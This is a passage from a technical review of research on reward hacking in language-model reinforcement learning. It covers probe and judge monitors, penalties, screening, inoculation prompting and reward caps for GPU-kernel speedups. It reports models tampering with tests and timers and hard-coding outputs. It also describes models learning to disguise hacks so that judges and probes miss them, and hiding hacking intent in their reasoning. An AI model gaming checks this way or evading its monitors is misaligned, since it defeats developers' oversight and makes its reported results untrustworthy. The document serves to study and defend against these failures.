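| Loophole, no penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Additive penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

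The multiplicative penalty did somewhat better than a judge based on Claude 4.5 Haiku, but the paper gives only one figure per condition, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. A good deal of hacking remained, possibly because z measures suspicion relative to the group. If all 16 rollouts are hacks, those with below-average suspicion scores keep their full reward.

The paper specifies that the score comes from the state at the last token of the prompt, but all rollouts in a group share the same prompt. Their scores would be identical, z would be zero, and the penalty would not change their relative rewards. The reported results make sense only if the score comes from the model's response, so anyone reproducing the method would also need to check which state to use.

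### A monitor prepared before hacking begins

In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) prepared a monitor before the model had learned to hack. They studied GPT-OSS-20B in a coding environment with three known flaws in its test system. The prompt described the flaws and told the model not to exploit them. Before training, the model hacked in 5 of 1,995 responses. After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, fixed rules flagged 970 responses.

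To get examples of hacks in advance, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write about 1,000 responses. Half used an exploit, and the rest either considered and rejected one or never mentioned any. They then ran these responses through the original GPT-OSS-20B and recorded its internal states.

Representational Effective Theory (RET) compresses the history of the model's internal states up to each token into 128 numbers, called a macrostate. This lets RET use patterns that develop over many tokens, which a simple linear probe can't do. RET trains one network to produce the macrostates and another to predict the next macrostate from the current one. For the hack monitor, training also pushes the first of the 128 numbers to be high on tokens where the model adopts or carries out an exploit.

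On 553 responses from the trained model, the unchanged monitor distinguished hacking tokens from other tokens with an AUC of 0.995. It flagged a response when at least 20 tokens scored above 0.7. This rule caught all 278 hacked responses and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 275. The reasoning in ten of those 14 included passages about hacking. If 1% of responses were hacks, about five in six flagged responses would be false alarms. The researchers had looked at the trained model's responses when choosing the threshold, so the test was not completely blind.

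RET can also show training which part of a response to discourage. Ustaomeroglu and Qu gave each token a formatting reward between 0 and 1, plus

- −4 if the token's score was above 0.5
- +4 for the other tokens if the response passed the tests without raising an alarm
- 0 for the other tokens in all remaining cases

Each token then gets its own centered advantage. In a flagged hack, the tokens that carry out the exploit get the penalty, and the other tokens get no more reward than they would in a failed response.

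The researchers ran this training for 720 steps with three random seeds. Hacking stayed near zero in all three runs, and the models solved more held-out problems without hacking than models trained without a penalty. Penalties from an ordinary linear probe worked equally well, although that probe detected hacks less accurately than RET. A difference-of-means probe flagged ordinary text, and the researchers stopped its run at step 90 after the reward had fallen to zero. A probe therefore needs testing on honest responses before it can affect the reward, but this experiment gives no reason to choose RET over a linear probe for training.

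### Measuring reasoning effort

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* starts from the idea that a hack usually takes less effort than solving the task. If so, a hacking model should be able to earn the reward long before it reaches the end of its written reasoning. The paper calls its test TRACE, but it is unrelated to Deshpande and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. It works as follows:

1. Cut a rollout's reasoning short at several points.
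2. At each point, make the model answer immediately.
3. Score the answer with the training reward, or by the share of tests it passes.
4. Plot the score against the share of reasoning kept, and calculate the area under the curve.

The area is about 0.8 if a model earns the full reward from 20% of its reasoning onward, and about 0.1 if it needs 90%. This area measures how early one rollout succeeds, so it differs from the AUC used to evaluate probes.

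The researchers trained models with and without loopholes. In the mathematics experiment, the area rose sharply when a model began to hack and stayed low for the non-hacking model. Reasoning length did not separate the two. A real training run has no non-hacking model for comparison, so the researchers use the starting model's average as the threshold and treat higher values as hacks.

In one coding experiment, the prompt contained the solution and told the model to admit any use of it. The truncation test made many mistakes, with an F1 score of about 0.6, but a 32-billion-parameter judge that read the reasoning scored less than 0.1. In mathematics, where the answer was disguised as a problem number, the test scored nearly 1.0 and a larger judge about 0.7.

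The test can't be used when a model writes no reasoning, as happened with Qwen2.5-1.5B when the checker accepted any program that contained a certain keyword. False alarms are likely if a model that isn't hacking has memorized the solution or the task is easy for it. The threshold will be too high if the starting model already hacks, for example because it learned to during fine-tuning.

The test also requires several extra answers per rollout, so it makes sense to test only a sample of rollouts. The experiments used single answers instead of long sessions with tools. For a coding agent, developers would have to restore the files to their state at each point where the rollout is cut, and an exploit that takes many commands might require as much effort as honest work. The test seems best suited to simple hacks hidden behind plausible reasoning.

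### New hacks, other models and later checkpoints

A probe may miss a kind of hack that was absent from its training data. When Jiang and colleagues left out hard-coded outputs, HackTrace's main probe still detected them with an AUC of 0.99, but when they left out test tampering, its AUC for tampering was only 0.76. Training on examples of cheating in the solution evidently did little to help the probe detect cheating in the tests.

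Changing the environment caused a larger drop. On MBPP problems, the main probe scored 0.63, while an alternative that learned how much weight to give each token scored 0.92. On transfer from editable to read-only tests, the main probe scored 0.96 and the alternative 0.67. Developers therefore need labelled rollouts from a new environment to find out which probe works there.

RET's synthetic examples covered the same three exploits that the model later learned, so the main experiment did not test RET on a new hack. In a separate experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu adjusted the model's internal states during generation to lower its RET score. This eliminated the known exploits, but one program still passed the tests by returning prepared answers in order. Wu and Tang have better evidence of transfer because their sentences contained no coding hacks, but they tested only one type of loophole. The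 truncation test needs no examples of hacks. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* also identified the loopholes in its own experiments by grouping tasks by score and comparing the text in each group.

Probe weights generally can't be copied from one model to another, because the same position in two models' internal states need not represent the same thing. The procedures seem to work on other models if researchers fit a new probe. Jiang and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.987 with a combined detector for Llama-3.1-8B. With Qwen3-14B, a new probe reduced hacks from 95.9% of passes to 4.0%. Wu and Tang reduced the hack rate from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B. The RET experiments used only GPT-OSS-20B, and none of these models is nearly as large as the leading systems.

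Training also changes the model's internal states, which could make a probe built before training less accurate. Wu and Tang extracted the shortcut direction again after reinforcement learning and found it almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. But those runs did not penalize the shortcut score, so nothing in training rewarded the model for changing the direction.

HackTrace's main probe did face that pressure. Its AUC on the model's own passing rollouts was 0.89 in steps 121–240 and 0.98 in steps 241–360, though few hacks remained to test it on. RET still flagged nearly all of a fixed set of known hacks after 720 steps of training with the token penalties.

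When Ustaomeroglu and Qu instead put the monitor's score directly into the training loss, each update pushed the weights toward a lower score. By step 720, hacking had returned in most of these runs, and the monitors no longer flagged any of the known hacks. RET's main version still ranked hacking tokens above honest ones, with an AUC of 0.99, but the scores had fallen below the alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold might restore the alarms, though the researchers did not test this.

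Developers can check for such a shift by running the same known hacks and honest responses through each checkpoint and logging the scores.

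## Using a detector inside the reward without teaching concealment

If a monitor's flags lower the reward, the model can regain reward either by solving the task honestly or by obfuscation, which means continuing to hack in a form the monitor no longer recognizes. Whether training favours honest solutions or obfuscation depends on how the flags affect the model's updates and on what the monitor misses.

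### What each response does to the update

A penalized rollout stays in its group with a lower reward, while screening removes the rollout, so it affects neither the other rollouts' advantages nor the model. Repairing the environment makes the same trick fail the tests.

Inoculation prompting leaves the rewards unchanged and edits the training prompt to permit or even request the hack. The developer removes this text before using the model, hoping the model has learned to hack when told to rather than in general. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains the method as tying the bad behaviour to prompts outside the model's normal use.

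Suppose 16 rollouts on a LeetCode puzzle include 4 hacks, 2 honest passes and 10 failures, and the monitor flags 3 of the hacks and nothing else. A pass earns 3.5 and a failure 0.5, as before. The table shows the normalized advantages.

| Response | Flagged hacks (3) | Missed hack (1) | Honest passes (2) | Failures (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.25 | +1.25 | +1.25 | −0.75 |
| Penalty of 3 | −0.47 | +2.02 | +2.02 | −0.47 |
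| Penalty of 6 | −1.58 | +1.58 | +1.58 | 0 |
| Screening | no update | +1.75 | +1.75 | −0.53 |
| Inoculation prompt | +1.25 | +1.25 | +1.25 | −0.75 |
| Repaired environment | −0.37 | −0.37 | +2.56 | −0.37 |

Like audits, both penalties and screening reinforce the hack that the monitor missed. If the monitor missed it because it differs from the others, training reinforces that difference too. Repair is the only response in the table that discourages all four hacks. Inoculation reinforces them as strongly as doing nothing, so its benefit depends on whether the model hacks only when given the inoculation prompt.

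### How accurate the monitor has to be

A simple calculation shows when a penalty makes honest work pay better than hacking. Write s for the chance that an honest attempt passes, r for the monitor's recall and f for its false-alarm rate. If the penalty is w times the 3 points for passing, a hack earns 3.5 − 3wr on average and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − 3wf. Honest work pays better when

s > 1 − w(r − f)

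Wong and colleagues work through one case, with w = 1 and a monitor that is right 90% of the time. A hack earns 0.8 on average, while an honest attempt earns about 1.25 at a solve rate of 35%, roughly their model's rate when hacking began. The table applies the formula to the other monitors they tested, using error rates measured before training.

| Monitor | Recall | False alarms | Solve rate needed for honest work to pay |
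|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B as a judge | 67% | 3.5% | 36% |
| Probe for deception | 51% | 9.6% | 59% |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Random errors, 50% accurate | 50% | 50% | 100% |

These are averages over puzzles. On a puzzle that the model almost never solves, hacking pays even under the 90% monitor.

In training, the 70% monitor with random errors matched or outperformed the judge, although by this calculation the judge should have suppressed hacking much better. The researchers made that monitor by flipping true labels at random, so its mistakes contained no pattern for the model to learn. The judge's mistakes did contain a learnable pattern, so its accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work as a penalty.

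### Three runs, then ten

The same team's first comparison, later presented as *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, had more encouraging results. With the best interventions, models performed as well as those trained without the loophole, and hacking did not increase significantly.

Those early coding experiments used three runs per condition. With perfect labels, hacking stayed near zero under penalties but rose to 0.9% with screening. Screening removed successful hacks but did not discourage failed attempts, which kept increasing. With imperfect monitors, hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs and only one penalty run. But penalties reduced coding ability more. At equal monitor accuracy, screened models solved about 2 percentage points more puzzles.

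Screening can also fail by removing too many rollouts. In one run the monitor flagged more than half of them, so the few hacks it missed had a large influence on the update. The results of inoculation varied widely between runs, and the prompt that protected best also reduced performance the most.

The November 2026 study repeated each condition with ten random seeds, each giving a different puzzle order, and doubled the length of the runs to 400 steps. Wong and colleagues mainly report the share of runs that hack. They count a run if hacks ever outnumber correct solutions, or if the model ever solves fewer than half as many puzzles as it did before training. This measure is more informative than an average hack rate because hacking tends either to stay rare or to take over, so an average of 30% could come from three runs out of ten in which it took over.

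By this measure, penalties from both realistic monitors failed in most runs. Models trained with the judge ended only slightly better at coding than they started, and those trained with the probe ended slightly worse.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because the probes learned from different data. In the first comparison, the researchers trained the probe on hacks from the same LeetCode environment, and using it as a penalty kept the hacking rate at 0%. The later probe learned from general examples of deception, which is closer to the situation of a developer who doesn't yet know the loophole.

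### How the models got past the monitors

To find out how the model evaded the probe, Wong and colleagues ran the same responses through the original model and the trained one, and compared the probe's scores. The model first wrote hacks that the probe would have missed from the start. Its internal states shifted only after hacking had become dominant, which lowered the probe's score for similar text. Evaluating only the final checkpoint would not have revealed this order. The model learned to evade the probe even though its only access to it was through the reward.

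The model trained against the judge learned to make hacks look like ordinary work. It added explanations after the code in 29% of hacks, compared with 5% without monitoring, and printed labeled test results in 21%, also compared with 5%. The judge had been instructed to ignore such justifications. Each feature correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so these tricks probably explain only part of the evasion.

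A stronger judge helped. Before training, GLM 5.1 had nearly the same recall and false-alarm rate as Qwen3-235B, but models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test puzzles, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3-235B. Letting the judge reason before answering made Qwen3-235B better and GLM 5.1 worse.

Evasion also worked against judges that were not used in training. In three runs, the Qwen3-235B judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and three other judges' accuracy fell by 30% to 34% on the same outputs. A second language model kept in reserve may therefore be unreliable too.

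The researchers also built a probe from hacks in three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty. The model did not hack in any of the repeated runs, and its internal states did not shift. In seven runs with new puzzle orders, the probe still suppressed hacking, but its scores drifted about as much as the deception probe's had, so a low hack rate doesn't prove that a monitor still works.

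### Stronger penalties and easier puzzles

Wong and colleagues varied how much of the reward came from the monitor. Weak or rare penalties didn't stop hacking, and they gave the model no incentive to evade them. With the false-alarm rate set to 1%, for example, the probe caught only 13% of hacks. By the formula above, honest work would then earn more reward than hacking only on puzzles that the model solves at least 88% of the time.

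Strong penalties suppressed hacking but shifted the model's internal states more. The worst setting gave the monitor twice the weight of correctness and made the penalty proportional to the monitor's score. In 40% of those runs, the model ended up writing only wrong answers that lowered the probe's score.

Screening with a probe avoided any shift in the model's internal states, presumably because the model can't learn what lowers the score from rollouts that are dropped. Some models trained this way still hacked in ways the probe had missed from the start. Screening with a judge brought no benefit.

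The paper recommends accepting many false alarms in return for high recall. This advice should be applied with care because the deception probe, at its most sensitive setting, caught 88% of hacks but also flagged 40% of the other responses. That setting penalizes a lot of honest code, yet it lowers the solve rate above which honest work earns more reward than hacking only from 59% to 52%.

Easier training data reduced hacking even without a monitor. The model initially solved 20% of the standard puzzles, and it hacked in all ten unmonitored runs. With a set that it solved 49% of the time, it hacked in 60% of runs and began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the runs on easy puzzles to 800 steps changed little, so the easier data did more than delay hacking.

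This is consistent with Deng and colleagues' finding that hacking starts earlier when easy puzzles come first, because that order keeps the hard puzzles, while Wong and colleagues replaced them. Wong and colleagues also recommend curriculum learning, but the experiment on easier data doesn't support that.

The improved designs worked unevenly outside coding. In a biography-writing task where the model earned reward by inventing facts, a stronger judge with a lower threshold cut hacking by 86 points, but better use of a probe cut it by only 9 because the probe caught about 30% of the hacks that emerged. All these experiments used Qwen3-4B, and none of the interventions fully removed hacking without reducing performance.

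### Complete detectors and partly blind ones

*Countdown-Code* tests penalties under much better conditions. Every hack in this arithmetic game requires changing one of two files, so comparing the files catches all of them. An honest solution earns 1, a failure earns 0, and a hack earns 1 − p, where the penalty p is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been primed to hack by fine-tuning on o4-mini's examples.

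| Intervention | Hack rate | Honest success in training |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | below 20% | recovers and keeps improving |
| Prompt that forbids changing the test | below 20% | about 40% |
| Stricter version of that prompt | below 20% | falls to zero |
| Inoculation prompt, removed for testing | below 20% | falls early, then partly recovers |
| Hacks removed from the fine-tuning data | near zero | about 78% |

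Larger penalties worked better, but even with the largest, a hack still earned a reward of 0.25, more than a failure. Presumably that penalty was enough because the model could learn to solve most of the puzzles. Penalties also reduced hacking on ordinary programming problems, from 38% to 15% of passing solutions on HumanEval. Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning began worked best. This requires an exact check of the data, but only once.

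*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game with a monitor designed to detect only hacks that replace the test with one that always passes. Under a penalty, Qwen3-8B stopped using this hack entirely. In about 26% of rollouts, it instead removed the rule that each number may be used only once, which the monitor would have missed. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

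Ward and colleagues propose GRAFT, which uses a monitor's flags to determine which weights each rollout updates. It adds two removable sets of weights to the model. Unflagged rollouts update both sets, while flagged rollouts update only the "forget" set, which the developer deletes after training. Since a flag never lowers the reward, the model gets no extra reward for avoiding the monitor.

With the forget set in place, the model used the detectable hack in up to 38% of rollouts. After the set was deleted, hacking of every kind fell to nearly zero. The model's solve rate on a version of the puzzles where hacking was impossible was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. GRAFT also trained the model on separate tasks without loopholes, using only the weights it would keep. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead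 of Penalizing It* that they tested only small models and simple monitors.

Inoculation reduced hacking in Ward and colleagues' experiment but did not eliminate it. It nearly eliminated hacking in *Countdown-Code*, but the prompt described the exact loophole, and a developer can write such a prompt only after finding the loophole. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites research in which sentences resembling the training prompt triggered the bad behaviour even when they meant the opposite. It also reports that Anthropic has used inoculation in production, to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

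### When the penalty reaches the reasoning

The clearest danger comes from rewarding or penalizing what the model writes in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues used a monitor that read the reasoning to detect hacks, and they also trained an agent against such a monitor. According to *Countdown-Code*, the agent at first openly rewrote grading scripts and checking functions. Under stronger pressure, it kept hacking at high rates but wrote reasoning that hid its intent. The agent could satisfy the monitor just by changing its wording, and it still received the full reward for passing.

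Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for a similar effect, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong. Google analysed a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the pressure against hacking had affected the model's reasoning. Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

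If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while hacks the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. A developer tracking the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the run was getting worse. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the silence.

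Developers can create this pressure by mistake. Anthropic traced its accidental training on reasoning to several misconfigurations in the software behind its environments. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the history (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning). One error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error affected a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's training, near the end of the run.

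Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that the first discovery should have led to a process that prevented the next. It estimates that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours of work, and that building a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Someone could read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function receives. If 8% of all its inputs contain reasoning, the chance of seeing none in the sample is about 0.02%. The same sample would almost certainly miss an error affecting fewer than one episode in 10,000. To catch such rare errors, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a saved rollout and checks whether the score changes.

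It is uncertain how much harm these errors did. Exposing a model's reasoning to the reward doesn't mean the reward punished every mention of a hack. Redwood thinks Anthropic's models express less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but suspects the accidents were not the main cause. A model that doesn't clearly separate its reasoning from its answer may carry habits from one to the other. Redwood notes that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on readable reasoning. The criticism of the process holds however much harm the errors did, because the company wanted to avoid this kind of training and repeatedly failed to.

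### Whether penalties on outcomes are different

Defenders of penalties can reply that these results do not rule out penalties based on what the program did, or on a monitor kept well apart from the reasoning. The evidence partly supports them. Google's comparison run suggests that the reasoning keeps much of its value for monitoring when the reward is computed without it. In *Countdown-Code*, the file comparison left no undetected way to hack, and penalties worked.

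A model can learn to mislead a monitor that reads its output even when its reasoning is kept out of the reward. Wong and colleagues trained their model without any written reasoning, and it still learned to mislead the judge. They also cite a study by Drori and colleagues in which supervising only the output made the reasoning less revealing. One explanation is Redwood's point about habits carrying over.

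Results are mixed for detectors that read the model's internal states. The monitors that Ustaomeroglu and Qu used for token penalties kept working, but the tests used exploits that the monitors already covered. Wong and colleagues' deception probe was much less closely tied to the hack, which left the model more room to evade it.

The risk of teaching concealment seems to depend most on whether a model can keep the hack while changing the evidence for it. A model can easily reword a comment or an explanation, but it can't tamper with a protected file without changing the file. Two language-model judges that read the same code are not very independent, even if different companies built them, because the same rewording could mislead both.

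### When each option is defensible

When a flag points to a specific flaw, the developer should fix the flaw first, because this also removes the reward from undetected hacks that exploit it. Fixes take time, and some shortcuts, such as finding a published solution online, can't be closed without removing something the task needs. Until the fix is ready, the developer can take the environment out of the training run.

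Penalties are reasonable when a program can establish the violation from files or logged actions and false alarms are rare. The model also needs a realistic chance of solving the task, since penalizing hacks on tasks it can't solve mainly teaches it to look for hacks that go undetected. The case for a penalty is weaker if only a language-model judge can recognize the violation. A strong judge may still be worth using for a short period, with people regularly checking programs it passes.

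For probes, screening is safer if the developer wants the probe to stay useful later. The developer should log the share of rollouts screened out and stop if it climbs, because the rollouts that remain may increasingly be hacks the probe missed. The developer should also count failed hacking attempts separately, because they can keep increasing even when successful hacks are screened out.

Inoculation makes sense when a known shortcut can't be removed or reliably detected and the main concern is that the habit will spread to ordinary use. It requires frequent tests without the special prompt, because the hacking rate during training will be high by design. It is a poor choice when the run is meant to teach the skill that the hack replaces.

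Monitors that read the model's reasoning belong outside the reward, where they can alert people and identify environments to repair. Even this creates some selection for hacks that the reasoning doesn't reveal, because developers will remove the hacks they can read about and keep training on the rest, but the pressure is much weaker than that from a penalty on every rollout. When Anthropic added a classifier for attempts to escape from training environments in the summer of 2026, it modified the version used in training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the classifier.

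## Setting upper limits on the reward

A penalty lowers the reward only for hacks that a monitor recognizes. Developers can also cap the reward, which limits the reward any rollout can receive, including unrecognized hacks.

Caps matter most when the reward is a measurement with no natural maximum. The usual coding example is training agents to write faster GPU kernels, the small programs that perform operations such as matrix multiplication on graphics processors. The reward often depends on the speedup, which compares the running time of a reference program with that of the new kernel:

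s = t_reference / t_new

Speedup is the baseline time divided by the new kernel's measured time, so a kernel that takes half as long has a speedup of 2. An error or exploit that brings the measured time close to zero produces an enormous speedup. Real speedups of that size are rare, so without a cap, the highest rewards go to the measurements that are most likely to be false.

### How one false measurement affects a group

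Suppose eight rollouts on a task produce correct kernels. Seven have genuine speedups between 1 and 2, and the eighth has a false speedup of 100. The table shows the normalized advantages when the reward is the raw speedup and when it is capped at 3.

| Measured speedup | Rollouts | Advantage without a cap | Advantage with a cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.36 | −0.82 |
| 1.2 | 2 | −0.36 | −0.52 |
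| 1.5 | 2 | −0.35 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.33 | +0.67 |
| 100 (false) | 1 | +2.47 | +2.16 |

Without a cap, the false result raises the group's mean reward to about 13.7, far above the reward of any legitimate kernel. Training then discourages the kernel that doubled the speed almost as strongly as the kernels that gained nothing. With the cap, the mean is 1.55, and the best legitimate kernel gets a positive advantage.

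The false result still ranks first under the cap, and its advantage falls only from 2.47 to 2.16. In this group, the cap does much more to protect the honest rollouts than to weaken the exploit. It weakens the exploit more when the training method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, reducing the false result's centered advantage from 86.3 to 1.45.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give a more general argument for bounded rewards. They write the reward as

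U = V + X

where V is the true value of a response and X is the error in the reward. The error is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential function. The paper asks whether a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its starting behaviour, can then keep training on course.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that penalizing a model's KL divergence from the starting model can fail badly as a safeguard against reward hacking. If the true value V is light-tailed and errors make the measured reward U heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model, with a true value no better than before. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

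The proof works by moving a little probability onto extreme outcomes. For example, suppose the starting model gets a reward above t with probability 1/t². Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a million to 1% adds at least 10 to the average reward and about 0.08 nats to the KL divergence. Producing rewards above one million once in 100,000 rollouts would give a similar gain and add only about 0.00015 nats. If the probability instead fell as e⁻ᵗ, each of these changes would add about 10 nats.

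A cap removes this cheap route. If every reward lies between 0 and C, a divergence of K nats can raise the average reward by at most

C · √(K / 2)

With a cap of 3 and a divergence of 0.02, the gain is at most 0.3. This follows from the same inequality that Moya and colleagues use to bound changes in the hack rate.

The cap has to apply to each rollout's reward. Kwa and colleagues show that applying a bounded function to the average reward does not work. Once the average is near its maximum, the model gains more by moving back toward its starting behaviour than by improving its responses.

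It's less clear how often this failure occurs in practice. The researchers examined two open reward models, which are networks trained to score responses, and found that their rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Speed measurements, which the researchers did not test, may be riskier because a program that tampers with the timer could report almost any time.

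Light tails do not guarantee safety either. The paper's result that the true value can rise without limit also requires the error to be independent of the true value. The researchers acknowledge that real rewards seem to violate this condition.

### A ceiling with early growth

A developer who caps the reward also has to decide how it rises toward the cap. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a bounded reward that grows quickly at first and then gradually levels off. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores each response. Their method, Preference as Reward, uses

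r_RL = σ(r − r_ref)

where r is the reward model's score for the response, r_ref is its score for a reference response, and σ is the logistic function. At first the two scores are usually close, so the curve is at its steepest. Going from 0 to 1 point above the reference raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.73, while going from 4 to 5 points above it adds only 0.01. The idea is to encourage early improvements and give little extra reward at high scores, where the researchers found hacking more likely.

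They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards. The table shows how often another language model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before reinforcement learning, after adjusting for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
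| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% |

The clipped score failed even though it has an upper limit. A likely reason is that the limit depends on the running mean, so the limit rises as the model learns to exploit the reward. In a separate test, lowering a fixed limit reduced the reward model's score but raised the win rate.

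Fu and colleagues got these results on dialogue, where the reward is a learned estimate of preference, and did not test code. The benefit was also smaller under GRPO, which has no critic. They think this supports their explanation that bounded rewards help largely by stabilizing the critic's predictions.

GRPO's normalization may be another reason. If seven rollouts in a group earn 0.98 and one earns 0.99, dividing by the standard deviation gives the best one an advantage of 2.47, the same as if the rewards had been 1 and 100. A reward that levels off gradually can therefore lose much of its effect. A hard cap avoids this because all scores above it earn the same reward.

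### Speedup rewards in GPU training

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a faulty speed measurement can distort training. The researchers trained a model on the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a GPU programming benchmark. In their initial version, 82 programs (32.8%) exploited a flaw in the timer by running work in parallel queues that the timer did not cover, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18x. After the researchers changed the timer to wait for all queues and added other protections, the final system had an average speedup of 3.12x and a median of 1.42x.

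*CUDA-L1* also rechecks any speedup above 3× or more than twice the previous best. A second GPU of the same type has to give a result within 10% of the first. This catches random hardware faults, but a timing exploit would probably produce the same false result on both GPUs. After a large jump in reward, a separate language model therefore examines the code, using the three most similar known hacks for comparison.

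Other teams use different functions of the speedup s. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) use 0.3 + s for a correct kernel and 0 for an incorrect one, with no cap. In *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026) use log₂ s, limited to between −0.5 and 4, so each doubling of the speed adds one point until the speedup reaches 16. They chose this function to keep extreme results from dominating training, but their experiments do not compare different caps.

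*AMDKernelVault* (2026) gives a kernel 0.4 for compiling, another 1.0 for correct output, and up to 1.5 for speed:

r_perf = min(0.375 · (log₂ s)², 1.5)

This reward reaches its maximum at a speedup of 4. The researchers describe the cap as a safeguard against noisy measurements and report that its exact value made little difference. However, because the logarithm is squared, going from 2 to 4 times the speed adds three times as much reward as going from 1 to 2. Fu and colleagues recommend the opposite pattern, in which the growth comes early.

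*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) uses a logistic curve similar to the one in Preference as Reward. A correct kernel with speedup s earns σ(s − 0.8), which is 0.55 at a speedup of 1 and 0.77 at a speedup of 2.

*CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead divides results into four grades. Its two baselines are a program run in the ordinary mode of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and the same program optimized by PyTorch's compiler.

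| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | −1 |
| Correct, but neither of the conditions below holds | 1 |
| Correct and more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch | 2 |
| Correct and more than 5% faster than both baselines | 3 |

Dai and colleagues argue that raw speedup is a poor reward because it is sensitive to outliers and favours tasks that are easy to speed up. To test this, they trained another version with raw speedup over the compiler as the reward.

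| Training reward | Correct kernels | Faster than the compiler | Mean speedup over the compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speedup | 96.8% | 60.4% | 1.25 |
| Four grades | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11 |

The bounded reward produced faster kernels than one that rose with every gain in speed, even though beating both baselines by just over 5% was enough for the top grade. This is the most direct evidence that bounding the reward can help on code. One possible reason for the result is that kernels that reliably beat the compiler often beat it by a wide margin.

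The experiment changed several things at once. The graded reward has a maximum, ignores small differences in speed, and adds a comparison with ordinary PyTorch. The researchers measured speed and correctness, so the comparison doesn't show whether the grades reduced hacking. Both versions trained with PPO, so a more stable critic could account for some of the gain.

### Comparing the reward designs

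The eight example rollouts show how these designs differ. The table shows each reward after GRPO's normalization, assuming that all outputs are correct and that the baselines all take the same time. For the first design, it includes only the speed term.

| Reward | Speedup of 1.2 | Speedup of 2 | False speedup of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmud and colleagues: logarithm, capped at 16 times | −0.43 | +0.12 | +2.39 |
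| *AMDKernelVault*: squared logarithm, capped at 4 times | −0.48 | +0.20 | +2.40 |
| Tehrani and colleagues: logistic curve | −0.51 | +0.62 | +2.17 |
| Dai and colleagues: four grades | +0.54 | +0.54 | +0.54 |
| Raw speedup, with the false result counted as a failure worth 0 | +0.04 | +1.43 | −2.03 |

All five designs give the honest speedup of 2 a positive advantage. The first design needs its cap to do this, because its logarithm alone would give that kernel an advantage of −0.07. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) uses an uncapped logarithm to stop speedups of 100 from dominating a search for better kernels. It uses the reward to guide the search and doesn't train on it, so a false result can misdirect the search but doesn't change any weights.

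The four grades remove the exploit's advantage entirely, but they also give the same reward to speedups of 1.2 and 2. Only the last design discourages the false result. *MusaCoder* (2026) uses this design, counting abnormally large speedups as failures.

Some surprising results are real. One *CUDA-L1* kernel ran 64 times as fast as the original by replacing a full matrix multiplication with a much simpler operation that gives the same answer. If the developer rejects every surprising result, a kernel like this counts as a failure, and training discourages one of the best solutions it has found.

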